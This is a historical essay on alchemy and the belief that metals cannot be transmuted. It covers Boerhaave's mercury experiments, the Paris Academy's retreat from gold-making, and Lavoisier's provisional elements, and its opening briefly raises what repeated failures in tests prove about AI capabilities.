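# Repeated failure as evidence of impossibility: alchemy, nuclear transmutation and AI behavior

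## What did alchemists attempt, and what can it mean to call it impossible?

Alchemy was a tradition of work on metals, medicines and other materials. It began in Greek-speaking Egypt in the first centuries CE, passed through the Islamic world and reached Latin Europe in the twelfth century. One of its defining aims was chrysopoeia, which the historian Lawrence Principe, in *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry*, defines as the search for the transmutation of base metals into gold. Centuries of attempts with furnaces and reagents failed, and chemists came to call transmutation impossible. Then, in the twentieth century, physicists changed one element into another and even made gold, using methods that no alchemist had. The chemists' verdict was right about the alchemists' methods but wrong about transmutation in general, so it is a good case for asking how much a long record of failure proves.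 People now draw similar conclusions about AI systems that fail at dangerous tasks in tests, or that nobody has yet seen behave dangerously.

The earliest surviving recipes from Egypt told artisans how to imitate the look of gold, silver and jewels with cheaper materials, according to Distillations' *Gold, Secrecy, and Prestige*, a review of Principe's book on alchemy. The idea of making real gold emerged only in the third century CE, when this craft knowledge met Greek speculation about the nature of matter. It lasted well over a thousand years, and Robert Boyle and Isaac Newton both pursued it seriously. The alchemists had a theory that was fairly good given what they could observe, so gullibility can't fully explain why the idea lasted.

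### Why gold-making looked reasonable

Alchemists believed that metals were compounds. One of the earliest known versions of the theory appears in Arabic writings of the ninth and tenth centuries attributed to Jabir ibn Hayyan. According to this version, every metal contains "mercury" and "sulphur", and metals differ in the proportion and purity of the two. "Mercury" meant roughly the moist and fluid part of a metal, and "sulphur" the fatty and earthy part, not exactly the liquid metal and the yellow mineral. If this were true, a workman who could adjust the mixture could turn lead into gold.

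Mines seemed to confirm this. Lead ore often holds some silver, and silver ore often holds some gold. As Distillations explains, people mistook these mixed ores for a half-finished process in which underground heat and water were slowly turning base metals into nobler ones. Muir (1902), in *The Story of Alchemy and the Beginnings of Chemistry*, quotes a description of this process published under the name of Basil Valentine. A vapor in the earth condenses into a kind of water, from which all metals grow and ripen. Valentine adds salt as a third ingredient and uses the varying proportions to explain why some metals are stable and others change easily.

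The theory was familiar enough to appear on the London stage. In Jonson's 1610 comedy *The Alchemist*, a swindler named Subtle defends it to a doubter named Surly. Surly finds it absurd to hatch gold in a furnace as the Egyptians hatch eggs. Subtle replies that an egg differs from a chicken more than metals differ from one another. Surly objects that an egg is a chicken in the making. Subtle answers that the same is true of lead and the other metals, which "would be gold, if they had time". He says that nature makes the imperfect metals from raw earth before it makes gold, and that the alchemist's art only speeds this up. He adds that people can breed bees and wasps from carcasses, as most of the audience believed, and that living creatures are far more perfect than metals. Jonson wanted the audience to laugh at the man paying for all this, but Subtle's argument is a fair summary of what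 honest alchemists believed.

A more sober version comes from Albert the Great, the thirteenth-century Dominican philosopher, whom *Aristotelianism, alchemy and corpuscularianism in the thirteenth century* (Rinotas, 2025) quotes at length. Albert compares the alchemist to a physician, who clears out corrupt matter that stands in the way of health so that the body can heal itself. The alchemist likewise cleans the quicksilver and sulphur in a metal and strengthens the powers at work in them, after which nature does the rest, with art "aiding and hastening the process". Since physicians also lose patients, anyone who thought this way had little reason to take a ruined batch as a sign that the goal was unattainable.

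Alchemists hoped that the philosophers' stone would do the hastening. They planned to prepare a small quantity of it, by long and secret operations, and then throw it onto molten or heated metal, which they called projection. The stone would turn many times its own weight into gold. Jonson has Subtle claim that each round of dissolving and congealing multiplies its strength by ten, so that one ounce converts first a hundred ounces of metal and after five rounds a million. Serious men made comparable claims. The physician Jan Baptista van Helmont wrote that he had been given a quarter of a grain of the stone and had used it to turn eight ounces of quicksilver into almost eight ounces of gold. At his rate of 600 grains to the ounce, that is about nineteen thousand times the weight of the stone. Because of reports like his, alchemists thought that others had succeeded and that the difficulty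 lay in finding out how.

### Elements, atoms and nuclei

Modern science instead distinguishes metals by their atoms, which make up all ordinary matter. An atom has a small, heavy nucleus, which contains protons and usually neutrons, surrounded by much lighter electrons. The number of protons is called the atomic number, and it alone determines which element the atom belongs to. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes.

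Gold has atomic number 79, mercury 80 and lead 82, so a mercury nucleus has one more proton than a gold nucleus, and a lead nucleus has three more. The only stable isotope of gold is gold-197, which has 79 protons and 118 neutrons, so making gold that lasts requires producing that nucleus.

Chemical reactions rearrange electrons and leave nuclei unchanged. Some alchemists knew how to use chlorine gas to make red crystals of gold chloride, a process that chemists lost and rediscovered only in the late nineteenth century. The crystals look nothing like gold, but every gold nucleus in them still has 79 protons, and a chemist can get the metal back. Melting, dissolving and distilling also leave nuclei unchanged, however many times a person repeats them.

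Transmutation, the change of one element into another, needs a change in the nucleus. Alchemists could not have described the problem this way. They thought lead and gold were compounds of the same ingredients, and furnaces routinely turn one compound into another.

### Four meanings of "impossible"

When people have said that metals cannot be transmuted, they have meant at least four different things.

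Sometimes the statement is only a report that no one has done it. Albert wrote in the 1250s that he had "rarely or never found" an alchemist who could carry the whole process through. The ones he knew used a yellow elixir to color a metal like gold without changing its substance. He did not conclude that the art was hopeless; the comparison with physicians comes from the same book. Other writers drew a much harsher conclusion from the same kind of report. Bernard de Fontenelle, secretary of the Paris Academy of Sciences in the early eighteenth century, called the philosophers' stone a vain idea, and Principe records his assertion that alchemists had never made a single grain even of an imperfect metal. Almost two centuries later, Muir classed gold-making among the imaginary manufactures and wrote that "not the thousandth fragment of a grain" of the product had ever appeared. These reports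 may well be accurate, but an impossibility verdict, the judgment that something cannot be done, goes further than any of them.

A stronger claim is that the thing is impossible by given means, so that one class of methods will never work, though others may. Thomas Aquinas came close to this in the 1250s. He argued that alchemists make something that only looks like gold on the outside, because they use the heat of a fire, whereas real gold forms through the heat of the sun in particular places where a "mineral power" is at work. He concludes that art cannot make real gold by any means, but his reason is narrower. It rules out furnaces, and would be much weaker if somebody could reproduce the underground conditions. He seems to have allowed for other methods himself, since in the *Summa theologica* some twenty years later he says that if alchemists did make real gold, they could lawfully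 sell it as such.

Calling transmutation impossible can also mean that it costs too much. In 2025 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, reported that near misses between lead nuclei in the Large Hadron Collider had produced some 260 billion gold nuclei. That is about 90 picograms of gold, worth far less than a cent, from one of the most expensive machines in the world. Someone who knows this and still says that nobody can turn lead into gold is talking about money. The pious investors in Jonson's play make the same complaint. They have already spent about a hundred and twenty pounds on the work, and they send word that they will pay nothing more until they see projection. Their judgment doesn't depend on a theory of metals, and a judgment about cost can go out of date even if nobody's beliefs about nature change. The company Marathon Fusion has proposed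 making gold as a by-product of fusion power. Fast neutrons would knock one neutron out of mercury-198, producing mercury-197, which decays into stable gold with a half-life of about 64 hours. This is still a proposal, and engineers would have to work out whether it would be profitable.

The strongest claim is that something is physically impossible, meaning that the laws of nature forbid it by any method. A thirteenth-century text that circulated under the name of the Venerable Bede makes this kind of claim about turning iron or copper into gold. Its argument depends on the Aristotelian idea of a substantial form, not on how many alchemists had tried. A substantial form is what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, as opposed to accidents such as its color. According to the text, no art can put a substantial form into the specific being of another form, so alchemists can change copper's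 appearance but cannot make it gold.

The most influential medieval denial, by the Persian philosopher Avicenna (c. 980–1037), slides between these claims within a page or two. Avicenna accepted the sulphur-mercury theory, as Linden (2014) notes in *Avicenna (c. 980-1037) De Congelatione et Conglutinatione Lapidum*, so believing that metals are compounds did not commit a person to believing that alchemists could convert them. His text tells the alchemists that the species of metals cannot be transmuted, which reads like a law of nature. He supports this partly with the general principle that art is weaker than nature, and partly by arguing that the true differences between metals are hidden from the senses, so no one could remove such a difference or know that he had. Our ignorance of these differences is a good reason to doubt an alchemist who announces a success, but a poor reason to think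 that success cannot happen, since people can sometimes bring about a change that they do not understand. Further on, as Rinotas points out, the text narrows the denial to a claim about method by allowing that transmutation is possible if the alchemist first reduces the metal to its prime matter, the underlying stuff with no form of its own.

If the laws of nature forbid something, then nobody has done it, no method will do it, and no amount of money will achieve it. But none of these last three claims implies the first. Something may never have happened because nobody has found the right method, and every method in use may fail even though an untried one, perhaps one nobody has thought of yet, would work.

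Refuting each claim also takes a different discovery. In 1941, physicists at Harvard bombarded mercury with fast neutrons and obtained gold, all of it in radioactive isotopes. This refuted the doctrine that nothing can turn one metal into another, but it didn't show that an alchemist's furnace could do so or that anyone could make gold at a profit.

### The dates, and the question

- Third century CE: alchemists in Egypt take up the idea of making real gold.
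- About 1200: Alfred of Sareshel translates Avicenna's denial into Latin and adds it to a work by Aristotle, so that many readers take it for Aristotle's own opinion.
- 1404: the English Parliament makes the "multiplication" of gold and silver a felony.
- 1722: the chemist Étienne-François Geoffroy reads a paper on alchemical frauds at a public meeting of the Paris Academy, part of the Academy's break with gold-making.
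- 1919: Ernest Rutherford reports that fast particles from a radioactive source can break up nitrogen nuclei.
- 1941: the Harvard group makes radioactive gold from mercury.
- 2025: CERN reports the gold nuclei from lead.

For most of this period, laboratory work added more failures but few new kinds of evidence. It included the Dutch chemist Herman Boerhaave's long, patient trials with mercury in the eighteenth century. People's conclusions varied far more than the failures did. Albert thought that most alchemists were bad at their job, while Fontenelle, who had several more centuries of failures to consider, thought that the whole idea was empty. Neither man could have known about nuclei, and they would not have learned about them from another thousand failed batches. A record of failure plainly supports the claim that a thing has not been done. Can it support any of the other three claims,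 and if so, what else is needed?

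## What did the failed experiments test?

The best record of such failures comes from Herman Boerhaave, a professor of medicine, chemistry and botany at Leiden. He gave up his chair of chemistry in 1729 to have more time for chemical work (Alfonso-Goldfarb, Ferraz and Waisse, *Chemical remedies in the 18th Century*), and five years later he published fifteen experiments on mercury. They came too late to explain why chemists gave up on making gold, since Principe dates the disappearance of gold-making from chemistry to around 1720. But Boerhaave weighed almost everything and reported his broken retorts and spilled mercury, so a reader can work out fairly exactly which ideas his failures count against.

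### The claim about mercury

*Some Experiments concerning Mercury* (1734) first sets out the beliefs that Boerhaave thought all alchemists shared. Most of these come from the familiar theory that metals grow underground from mercury and sulphur, with the addition that each metal has its own seed. On this account, ordinary mercury has a flaw from its first formation, so closely bound to it that only a very difficult art can remove it. Mercury without the flaw would be extremely heavy and perfectly simple, and it would nourish the seed of any metal. Gold dissolved in it and kept warm would multiply.

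According to Boerhaave, the adepts told people to seal the material in clean glass and keep it gently warm, at the heat of May, which he puts at 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He says they gave this instruction because mines are seldom as warm as a healthy human body and often cooler than 66 degrees.

The alchemists claimed that gold could be made in two steps, by purifying mercury and then growing gold in it. Boerhaave's experiments mostly tested the purification. They also tested a cruder claim he had found in many recipes, that mercury and fire alone would yield gold or silver within a few months.

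### Eight months in a mill and 511 distillations

For the first experiment he bought 16 ounces of mercury, strained it through leather and ground it with water and salt to see whether any dirt came out. He dried it for three days over a fire in a glass bottle and corked the bottle while it was warm. Then he packed the bottle in bran inside a wooden box and fastened the box to the hammer block of a wind-powered fulling mill, a mill that pounds woolen cloth. The mill shook the bottle day and night, whenever the wind blew, from 1 March to 13 November 1732. When he opened the bottle, the weight had not changed, but a soft black powder that tasted of copper covered the mercury.

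An alchemist could take this powder for mercury's inborn impurity separating out. Boerhaave suspected this too, so he distilled mercury 61 times and shook two ounces of it in the same way for the same length of time. If distillation had removed the impurity, there should have been less powder. Instead, over an eighth of the distilled mercury's weight turned to powder, against about one part in 128 for mercury as sold by merchants. The comparison is imperfect because he shook 16 ounces of the ordinary mercury and only two of the distilled, and he wonders in his notes whether a smaller quantity gives more powder. He got stronger evidence by heating 146 grains of the black powder until the retort glowed red. Of this, 122 grains came over as bright, tasteless, ordinary mercury, and a little more stuck to the glass.

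Distilling left a different powder behind, bright red and violently purgative. To get more, he distilled 18 ounces of mercury 52 times, then 448 times more, pouring the mercury back after each round. He ended with about two ounces of powder. Another ten rounds, which brought his count to 511, gave seven grains more. He concluded that the mercury was still making powder as fast as fresh mercury does, so the powder could hardly be a contaminant that was running out.

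His own figures don't support this. The first 52 distillations gave about five grains each, the next 448 less than two, and the last ten less than one. He was distilling less mercury by the end, and he noticed that a hotter fire seemed to turn some of the powder back into mercury, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that an impurity was running out. But because the yield of powder fell, it could not settle the question.

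Heating the red powder gave more conclusive evidence. Three hours near red heat turned about half of it back into mercury, and four hours at full red heat turned back nearly all the rest. The recovered mercury had all its original properties. This showed that the powder was made of mercury, though someone could have mistaken it for dirt and thrown it away.

Fifteen grains of dark residue were left after this last fire. He kept the residue red hot in an open crucible in front of a bellows, then melted most of it with borax into a glassy lump. He sent the lump and the remaining residue to a sworn assayer in Amsterdam for the standard test for gold and silver. In this test, the assayer melts the sample with lead in a porous cup and blows air over it. The lead oxidizes and soaks into the cup, taking the base metals with it, and any gold or silver stays behind as a bead. The assayer found no bead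 in either sample.

### What the powders were

The red powder was mercuric oxide, which forms when mercury is kept near its boiling point, about 357 °C, and takes up oxygen from the air. At around 500 °C the oxide breaks up again into mercury and oxygen gas. Apothecaries already sold it as a medicine under the name *mercurius praecipitatus per se*, which Alfonso-Goldfarb and colleagues include in a list of the mercury preparations of the time. Forty years later Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier heated the same powder and collected the gas.

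Boerhaave let the gas escape, but he came close to noticing it. When he heated the last 457 grains of powder, he lost 22 grains. He asked whether they had scattered, or whether the fire had first added this weight to the mercury and then driven it off. The powder was mercuric oxide, which is about 7 percent oxygen by weight, so he should have lost about thirty grains. His second guess was nearly right, but the added weight had come from the air.

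The black powder was mostly mercury, broken into droplets too small to shine and probably coated with a thin film of oxide that kept them from merging. The fifteen grains of dark residue are harder to identify. They were probably dirt or matter from the glass, since mercuric oxide could not have survived that heat.

### What Boerhaave concluded

Boerhaave begins the paper by defending the alchemists. He says that many wise men think what the alchemists promise is impossible "both to Nature and Art", but that it is "rash to condemn" what the alchemists hold possible, because it is safer to believe a craftsman about his own craft than a stranger to it.

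After the assays, he writes bluntly of the recipes that "This Mercury remained Mercury" and that in many years of work he had not seen even the beginnings of gold. But his denials are specific, and he never says that transmutation is physically impossible. He concludes that distillation does not separate mercury into pure and impure parts, and that 511 distillations "could not yet" change the smallest particle of it into gold or silver. He thinks the alchemists' sulphur is probably something very like fire, but says the experiments do not show that it is fire. Distillation alone will hardly purify mercury, he writes, but "some more secret Work" perhaps might. He also complains that the yield is next to nothing for the expense and labor.

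Even Boerhaave's narrow claim about distillation was slightly too strong. Natural mercury is a mixture of isotopes, and in 1920 Johannes Brønsted and George de Hevesy partly separated them by letting mercury evaporate in a vacuum. The two portions differed in density by much less than one part in a thousand, a difference far too small for Boerhaave's balance to detect.

Boerhaave's last experiment shows how open he had left the matter. The medieval author known as Geber had written that pure mercury is heavier than gold, and Boerhaave spent years preparing samples to check this. He measured gold at 19.24 times the density of water and once-distilled mercury at 13.57. Mercury that he had treated with gold, silver or lead lay between 13.55 and 13.58. The modern figure at room temperature is about 13.55, so these measurements were very accurate. But mercury that he had distilled 511 times gave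 14.11, nearly a tenth of the way to gold. Pure mercury is never that dense under ordinary conditions, so something must have gone wrong with the measurement or the sample. He insisted that nobody could fault his instruments, and left it to "proper Judges" to decide whether more of the same work could make mercury as dense as gold.

Boerhaave continued the work himself. The Royal Society printed his second paper, *Experiments with quicksilver*, in 1736, and he was still writing about boiling mercury in May 1737, the year before he died. According to Alfonso-Goldfarb and colleagues, his later experiments eventually led him to reject the idea that mercury is the principle of metals. He then looked for the principle in another substance, called "Gur". After a long run of failures, one of the most careful chemists in Europe concluded that he had been using the wrong ingredient, but he still assumed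 that metals have a common one.

His public attacks on alchemy may have had less to do with experiment. Hendriksen (2018), in *Criticizing Chrysopoeia*, grants that his growing doubts rested partly on experiment, but argues that Dutch professors' rhetoric against the excesses of chemistry had more to do with moral and social motives.

### How much ground the trials covered

Boerhaave varied the time, the number of repetitions, the heat and, to a lesser extent, the ingredients. Others varied the ingredients much more. Hendriksen describes Goossen van Vreeswijck, a Dutch mining expert who ran up to seven ovens day and night in Nijmegen in 1667 and 1668. His materials included saltpeter, vitriol, sulphur, arsenic, antimony, lime, vinegar and all the common metals. He distilled, roasted and sublimed them (turned them to vapor and let it settle as a solid), and by his own account he gained only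 ashes and dirt.

The two men searched widely by a chemist's standards, but everything they did to their materials rearranged electrons and left the nuclei alone. Even the temperature varied less than it might seem, because on the absolute scale, which starts from the lowest possible temperature, a red-hot retort is only three or four times as hot as a mild day. Changing a nucleus takes millions of times more energy per atom than any furnace supplies. Mercury was a good choice of starting material, and the Harvard physicists used it too in 1941, but they needed fast neutrons to change its nuclei, and heating it in a retort could not do that however long it went on.

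Boerhaave's 511 distillations were one long experiment on a single lot of mercury, so it is misleading to count them as 511 failed attempts to make gold. Repeating the process was a sensible way to test the recipes because, according to them, attempts failed when people gave up too soon. If long heating slowly ripened mercury into gold, five hundred rounds should have produced at least a trace. But the five-hundredth round added practically nothing to what the first had shown about whether any method at all could make gold. Similarly, nobody could split water into its elements by distilling it, however often they tried. William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle split it in 1800 with an electric battery, which had only just been invented.

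A hundred more alchemists with a hundred more furnaces would all have failed for the same reason, even though their failures would have been independent in the sense that none caused another. Together, such failures are very strong evidence that furnaces cannot transmute metals. They provide little evidence about untried methods, and none of the alchemists could have known how many of those there were.

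### Why some alchemists thought they had succeeded

To the people adding to it, the record seemed to include some successes. Van Vreeswijck had worked with the alchemist Dierik van Cal, who added a red stone to iron and seemed to turn it first into lead and then into gold. On his deathbed, Van Cal begged him to continue the work. Hendriksen relates that Van Vreeswijck tried but could not repeat the result, and that local physicians thought the stone was only glass made from antimony. Wilhelm Homberg, a leading chemist of the Paris Academy, also claimed to have made gold. Some reported successes were swindles like those Geoffroy described in 1722, but honest people could also be fooled, mainly in two ways.

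Some alchemical recipes made something that looked like gold. Chemists who repeated old recipes in the 1980s, some of them with Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science, found that several work as written. Heating tin with sulfur gives a blackish sulfide, but adding sal ammoniac to the mixture gives golden-yellow flakes that European craftsmen called mosaic gold. A Chinese recipe from about the year 300 makes the same product with alum instead of sulfur, and the modern version took five days at 500 °C. In another recipe by the same author, Ko Hung, the alchemist throws a colored powder onto molten lead, and a brilliant golden sheen spreads across the surface. The sheen is a very thin film of yellow lead oxide with bright metal shining through it. Roasting copper oxide with silver sulfide produces an alloy that is gold-colored all the way through.

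Someone who knew the product was an imitation could sell it as one, and a believer in transmutation could take it for a success. Alchemists watched color more closely than any other property, but it is a poor guide because impurities, water content and grain size all change it. Boyle complained that alchemists often stopped at the color without checking whether their metal had gold's other properties. The assay with lead would have immediately exposed most of these products as imitations.

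An alchemist could also start with gold without knowing it. An assay would not reveal this mistake, because the gold it found would be real. He would have had to test his ingredients beforehand, or repeat the process without the supposed active ingredient. Gold does not boil away at the temperatures Boerhaave used, so any gold already dissolved in his mercury would have stayed in the retort and collected in the residue. The mercury he bought from merchants in Amsterdam happened to be free of gold. With a worse batch, the assayer might have found a speck of gold in the residue, and Boerhaave's careful experiment would have seemed to succeed.

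The powder that van Helmont received from a stranger may have been a case of this. He described it as heavy, saffron-colored and shining like powdered glass. The physician Johann Helvetius, who told a similar story about lead a few decades later, compared his to glass or pale sulphur. Both descriptions fit the yellow crystals left when a chemist dissolves gold in a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid and evaporates the liquid. Careful heating turns the crystals red, the color that most alchemists expected of the finished stone. The crystals should release gold and a gas when dropped into hot mercury or molten lead, and both men reported fizzing.

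This explains the color and the fizzing but not the amount. A quarter of a grain of the crystals contains less than 0.15 grains of gold, and van Helmont claimed almost eight ounces. With so little gold in it, the mercury would still have looked like mercury, and the metal would have failed any competent assay. Either he exaggerated, or somebody switched the metal, or something else happened that the story leaves out. Nobody has yet tested the reaction with the actual compounds.

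### What a failed repetition meant

A genuine recipe could fail even when followed carefully. A book published in 1604 under the name of Basil Valentine gives directions for making a golden-yellow glass from antimony ore. When Lawrence Principe followed them in the 1980s, he got no glass until he added a little silica, the main ingredient of sand. Valentine's Hungarian ore would have contained silica naturally, and it can also leach out of a crucible wall. The next step, extracting a red medicine from the glass with vinegar, failed until Principe guessed that the vinegar needed an ammonium salt that the text does not mention. Analysis showed that the supposed tincture of antimony contained no antimony and that its red color came from iron, which had got in from the ore or from an iron stirring rod.

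Chinese recipes for dissolving gold and cinnabar also depended on impurities in natural saltpeter. Some call for thirty to a hundred days in a sealed tube or jar, and most modern chemists have not waited that long.

Experienced alchemists had often seen a process work with ore from one mine and fail with ore from another, without knowing why. When a recipe for gold failed, an alchemist could reasonably suspect that an ingredient was missing. He could go on suspecting it after each new failure, because every batch differed from the last in ways he could not check. Principe found the missing ingredient for the glass, but no one has found one for gold.

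## Why did chemists conclude that metals could not be transmuted?

Gold-making was a central part of chemistry until the early eighteenth century. It then disappeared from public chemistry within a few years, although no decisive experiment had refuted it. Principe finds no evidence that chemists had learned something new about metals that ruled it out. The events he describes also don't fit very well with the usual explanation, that chemists stopped believing in gold-making because alchemists had failed for so long.

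### Old objections and a helpful new theory

Scholars had argued about transmutation since the Middle Ages, and the theoretical objections had hardly changed. Geber discussed some of them in the thirteenth century, Thomas Erastus repeated them in the sixteenth, and other critics did so in the seventeenth. Chemists are therefore unlikely to have found the same arguments newly convincing around 1720.

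Newer theories of matter made transmutation look easier. Many seventeenth-century philosophers thought that all bodies consist of particles of one universal matter, which differ only in size, shape and motion. If so, lead and gold are the same matter in different arrangements, and in principle any substance could turn into any other. The alchemists' own theory was narrower, since they expected only metals to turn into gold. Boyle, who tried to make gold himself, was a leading champion of the new view.

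Meanwhile, the attacks on gold-making were becoming less scientific. In the 1679 edition of his popular chemistry textbook, Nicolas Lemery picked out the weakest alchemical theories, mocked them as primitive, and claimed that all gold-making was fraud. But alchemists had long catalogued frauds themselves, to help one another avoid them. Principe concludes that the accusation could have done serious damage only once somebody made it persistently and with authority, which he thinks happened at the Paris Academy of Sciences.

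### Bans that the chemists ignored

The French state founded the Academy in 1666 and paid its members, which gave chemistry its first stable institution. This also made chemistry's bad reputation a problem for the state. Playwrights and gossips didn't distinguish much between the Academy's chemists and swindlers, and the police had arrested several chemists, including the lecturer at the royal garden, on charges of poisoning. Edme Mariotte, a member of the Academy, complained in a 1678 logic textbook that astrologers and chemists had often tricked curious people.

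Jean-Baptiste Colbert, the minister who set up the Academy, forbade its members only two topics, astrological prediction and the philosophers' stone. Principe points out that these were also the two topics most likely to cause political trouble, so the ban may not have been an early rejection of pseudoscience. The ban had little effect. Samuel Duclos, the Academy's foremost chemist, looked for the stone in the Academy's laboratory. After he died in 1685, a journal reported that he had renounced the search on his deathbed and burned his alchemical papers. Many of those papers still exist, so at least part of the story is false.

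In January 1686 Colbert's successor, the Marquis de Louvois, ordered the Academy to avoid any work on transmuting or multiplying metals, about which he "does not want to hear anything spoken". The Count of Pontchartrain repeated the ban in 1692. *Rêves d'or* (Principe, 2017) quotes Pontchartrain's explanation that the king did not want people to believe that his coins contained manufactured gold. Some people thought that alchemical gold was inferior to natural gold, so such a rumor could have lowered the value of the currency. None of the three ministers gave a scientific reason for the ban, and Pontchartrain's worry made sense only if many people believed that chemists could make gold.

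### Homberg's gold

Wilhelm Homberg joined the Academy in 1691 and was its chief chemist until he died in 1715. He had tried to turn mercury into silver in 1684. Through the 1690s he worked on a specially prepared mercury that alchemists considered the crucial ingredient of the stone, and he called transmutation an important part of chemistry in a draft textbook from those years. In 1702 he became chemistry tutor to the king's nephew Philippe, Duke of Orléans, who built a laboratory and bought an enormous burning lens for it. The two men first used the lens to try to turn silver into gold with sunlight.

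Homberg had a theory of how one metal might become another, according to *The Transmutations of Chymistry* (Pérez Pariente, 2022), a review of Principe's book about him. His lens could vaporize gold, but he cared less about the heat than about the concentrated light. He came to think that light consists of tiny particles that lodge in metals when the metals are heated, and he identified these particles with the alchemists' sulphur. This idea was part of a serious attempt to build a general theory of chemistry from experiments.

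In his *Essais de chimie*, published in the Academy's memoirs between 1702 and 1710, Homberg also claimed to have turned some mercury into gold. If the metal was gold, it was probably in his ingredients from the start, but his contemporaries did not know that. Leibniz wrote to him in 1711 to ask more about his experience with transmutation, because he thought such experiments would help to refute physicists whose theories of matter he disliked. Anyone judging by the record in 1711 would therefore have had to count a published report of success by the Academy's best chemist.

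### Fontenelle's campaign and Geoffroy's paper

Fontenelle, the Academy's secretary, wanted chemistry to be much less ambitious. He admired physics and Descartes, had little respect for a subject that could not be reduced to axioms, and thought chemists should mainly serve medicine. *Homberg's Chemistry* (2015) describes the same disagreement, in which Homberg tried to give chemistry its own theory and Fontenelle seemed to confine it to experiment. While Homberg was alive and had the duke's protection, Fontenelle could say little against him in public.

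In his official eulogy of Homberg, Fontenelle claimed that Homberg was "too capable to aspire to the Philosophers' Stone" and that he had left Paris as a young man to get away from a gold-maker. But Homberg had published an account of trying, at about that time, to turn mercury into silver with an oil distilled from human feces. Homberg left a finished version of his textbook to his student Étienne-François Geoffroy and asked him to publish it as soon as possible, but it never appeared. Principe thinks Fontenelle or the Academy may have suppressed it.

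In his own paper on alchemical frauds, read on 15 April 1722, Geoffroy never says that all gold-making is fraudulent, although the paper has often been credited with finally discrediting it. He describes crucibles with gold hidden under a false bottom and hollow stirring rods filled with gold. Most of the paper's material comes from a 1617 book by Michael Maier, an alchemist who wanted to help other alchemists recognize cheats, and Maier had taken much of his material from a 1597 work. Geoffroy owned more than seventy books on transmutation, and between 1704 and 1708 he had defended his own claim to have made iron from materials that contained no metal.

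Geoffroy's paper, an old list of tricks used by fraudulent alchemists, was almost the only one read at the Academy's public meetings that contained no new research, even though a committee chose these papers carefully. Principe connects the reading with the financial crisis of 1720. John Law's bank had issued far more paper money than France had gold to back, and the Duke of Orléans, by then Regent, had supported the scheme. A rumor spread that he had ordered the Academy's chemists to make up the shortage, and it was common enough for an English diplomatic agent to send London a special report on the Regent's work with Homberg. A public reading about alchemical fraud would have been a convenient way to answer the rumor.

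The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, since Principe infers the motive from the timing and the setting. He has better evidence that Fontenelle published the paper with a sarcastic commentary that distinguished Homberg's work from that of the "alchemists". Geoffroy had not used that word but had written "philosophical chemist", as French believers in transmutation usually did. By 1739 a popular author could describe chemistry as a useful science and alchemy as a discredited superstition, although a generation earlier the two words had meant much the same thing.

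### What the chemists did in private

In this account, written in about 2008, Principe dated the end of gold-making to the 1720s. He later searched French archives for evidence of why it had ended so suddenly, and found that it had continued. He reports in *Rêves d'or* that from 1720 to 1770 nearly all the Academy's chemists secretly worked on transmutation, or at least defended its possibility. According to Pérez Pariente, Principe found that more academicians practiced it after 1722 than before.

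Geoffroy was still interested in transmutation after his public paper. Charles Dufay collected information on it and experimented between 1723 and 1739, and he recorded some experiments as having turned silver into gold. After Dufay's death, his colleague Jean Hellot found flasks in his house that were meant for preparing the philosophers' stone, and Hellot then did similar experiments himself. Guillaume-François Rouelle, one of the most important chemists of the century, kept a secret laboratory in Paris for work on transmutation, but he openly told students in his lectures that ordinary physicists doubted it while the most learned chemists did not. Neither Fontenelle's campaign nor the experiments that Boerhaave published in the 1730s had persuaded these men.

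In the 1720s, then, Fontenelle made the search for gold embarrassing to admit to, but he did not end it, and he certainly did not convince the people best qualified to judge. Gold-making stopped being a public part of French chemistry in that decade, but the practice itself lasted about fifty years longer. Louis Figuier's nineteenth-century history of alchemy, reissued by Arbre d'Or, also dates alchemy's deep discredit to the end of the eighteenth century.

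Principe showed that failure had not persuaded chemists by 1720, but his reasons for that date don't explain why academicians stopped around 1770. He says he cannot yet tell what became of transmutation in Lavoisier's time. Another fifty years of disappointing results may have had some effect. Conditions also differed between countries. German authors went on publishing about gold-making into the 1760s, and some high-ranking Swedish chemists still hoped for success in the 1750s. Principe suggests this was because these countries lacked a central scientific authority like the Paris Academy, or because mining mattered more to their economies.

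### Lavoisier's provisional elements

In 1789 Antoine Lavoisier changed the question by redefining "element." In the *Preface of the Author* to his *Elements of Chemistry*, he dismisses most discussion of the number and nature of the elements as metaphysics. He writes that if "element" means the simple, indivisible atoms of matter, we probably know nothing about them. He instead uses the word for any substance that chemists cannot break down by analysis.

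Lavoisier accepted that substances chemists had failed to break down might still contain two or more ingredients. But "we have not hitherto discovered the means of separating them", and until somebody did, he thought chemists should treat them as simple. On this definition, calling gold an element means that chemists have so far failed to break it down. Lavoisier chose his words to avoid claiming that doing so was impossible.

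Lavoisier's definition still weakened the alchemists' case, without proving them wrong. Their best argument had been that metals are compounds, and a chemist could now ask them to prove it by taking one apart. Until they did, he had no reason to expect that anyone could turn one metal into another by adjusting its ingredients.

Lavoisier's caution soon proved justified. He had listed lime and several other earths as simple substances, though he suspected that they were oxides of unknown metals. In 1807 and 1808 Humphry Davy used an electric battery to get sodium and potassium from caustic soda and potash, and then calcium from lime. Furnaces had never decomposed these substances, but Davy's battery did so within about a year. According to Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, Lavoisier's definition dominated chemistry throughout the following century. For much of that time, chemists treated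 an element as a substance that no one had yet decomposed.

### Reasons to doubt that metals were simple

Some chemists expected transmutation to be achieved soon. In 1800, Christoph Girtanner asked what chemist would dare to deny that it was possible. Chemists could already turn sugar into a sour acid and diamond into a gas, and he thought that changing one metal into another should be easier. He predicted that transmutation would be "generally known and practised" in the nineteenth century (quoted in Anatrini, 2023, *The Mixed Blessings of Pragmatism*).

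An experiment in 1808 made this seem less far-fetched. Jöns Jacob Berzelius and Magnus Martin de Pontin passed a current through mercury in contact with a solution of ammonia. The mercury turned into what looked like an amalgam, an alloy of mercury with another metal. Davy found that the mercury had become solid and that its density had fallen from 13.5 to less than 3, though it had gained only about one part in 12,000 of its weight. It was still as shiny as a metal and conducted electricity like one. Davy called the supposed metal ammonium.

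Ammonia contains only nitrogen and hydrogen. If these two gases could combine into something that behaved like a metal, other metals might be compounds too. Berzelius and Pontin wrote that their result gave "a clearer idea of the decomposability of metals", even if it brought nobody nearer to making gold, and they apologized for an "almost alchemical" argument. In 1812 Berzelius listed ammonium among the metals in his textbook. But nobody isolated ammonium, and most chemists eventually lost interest.

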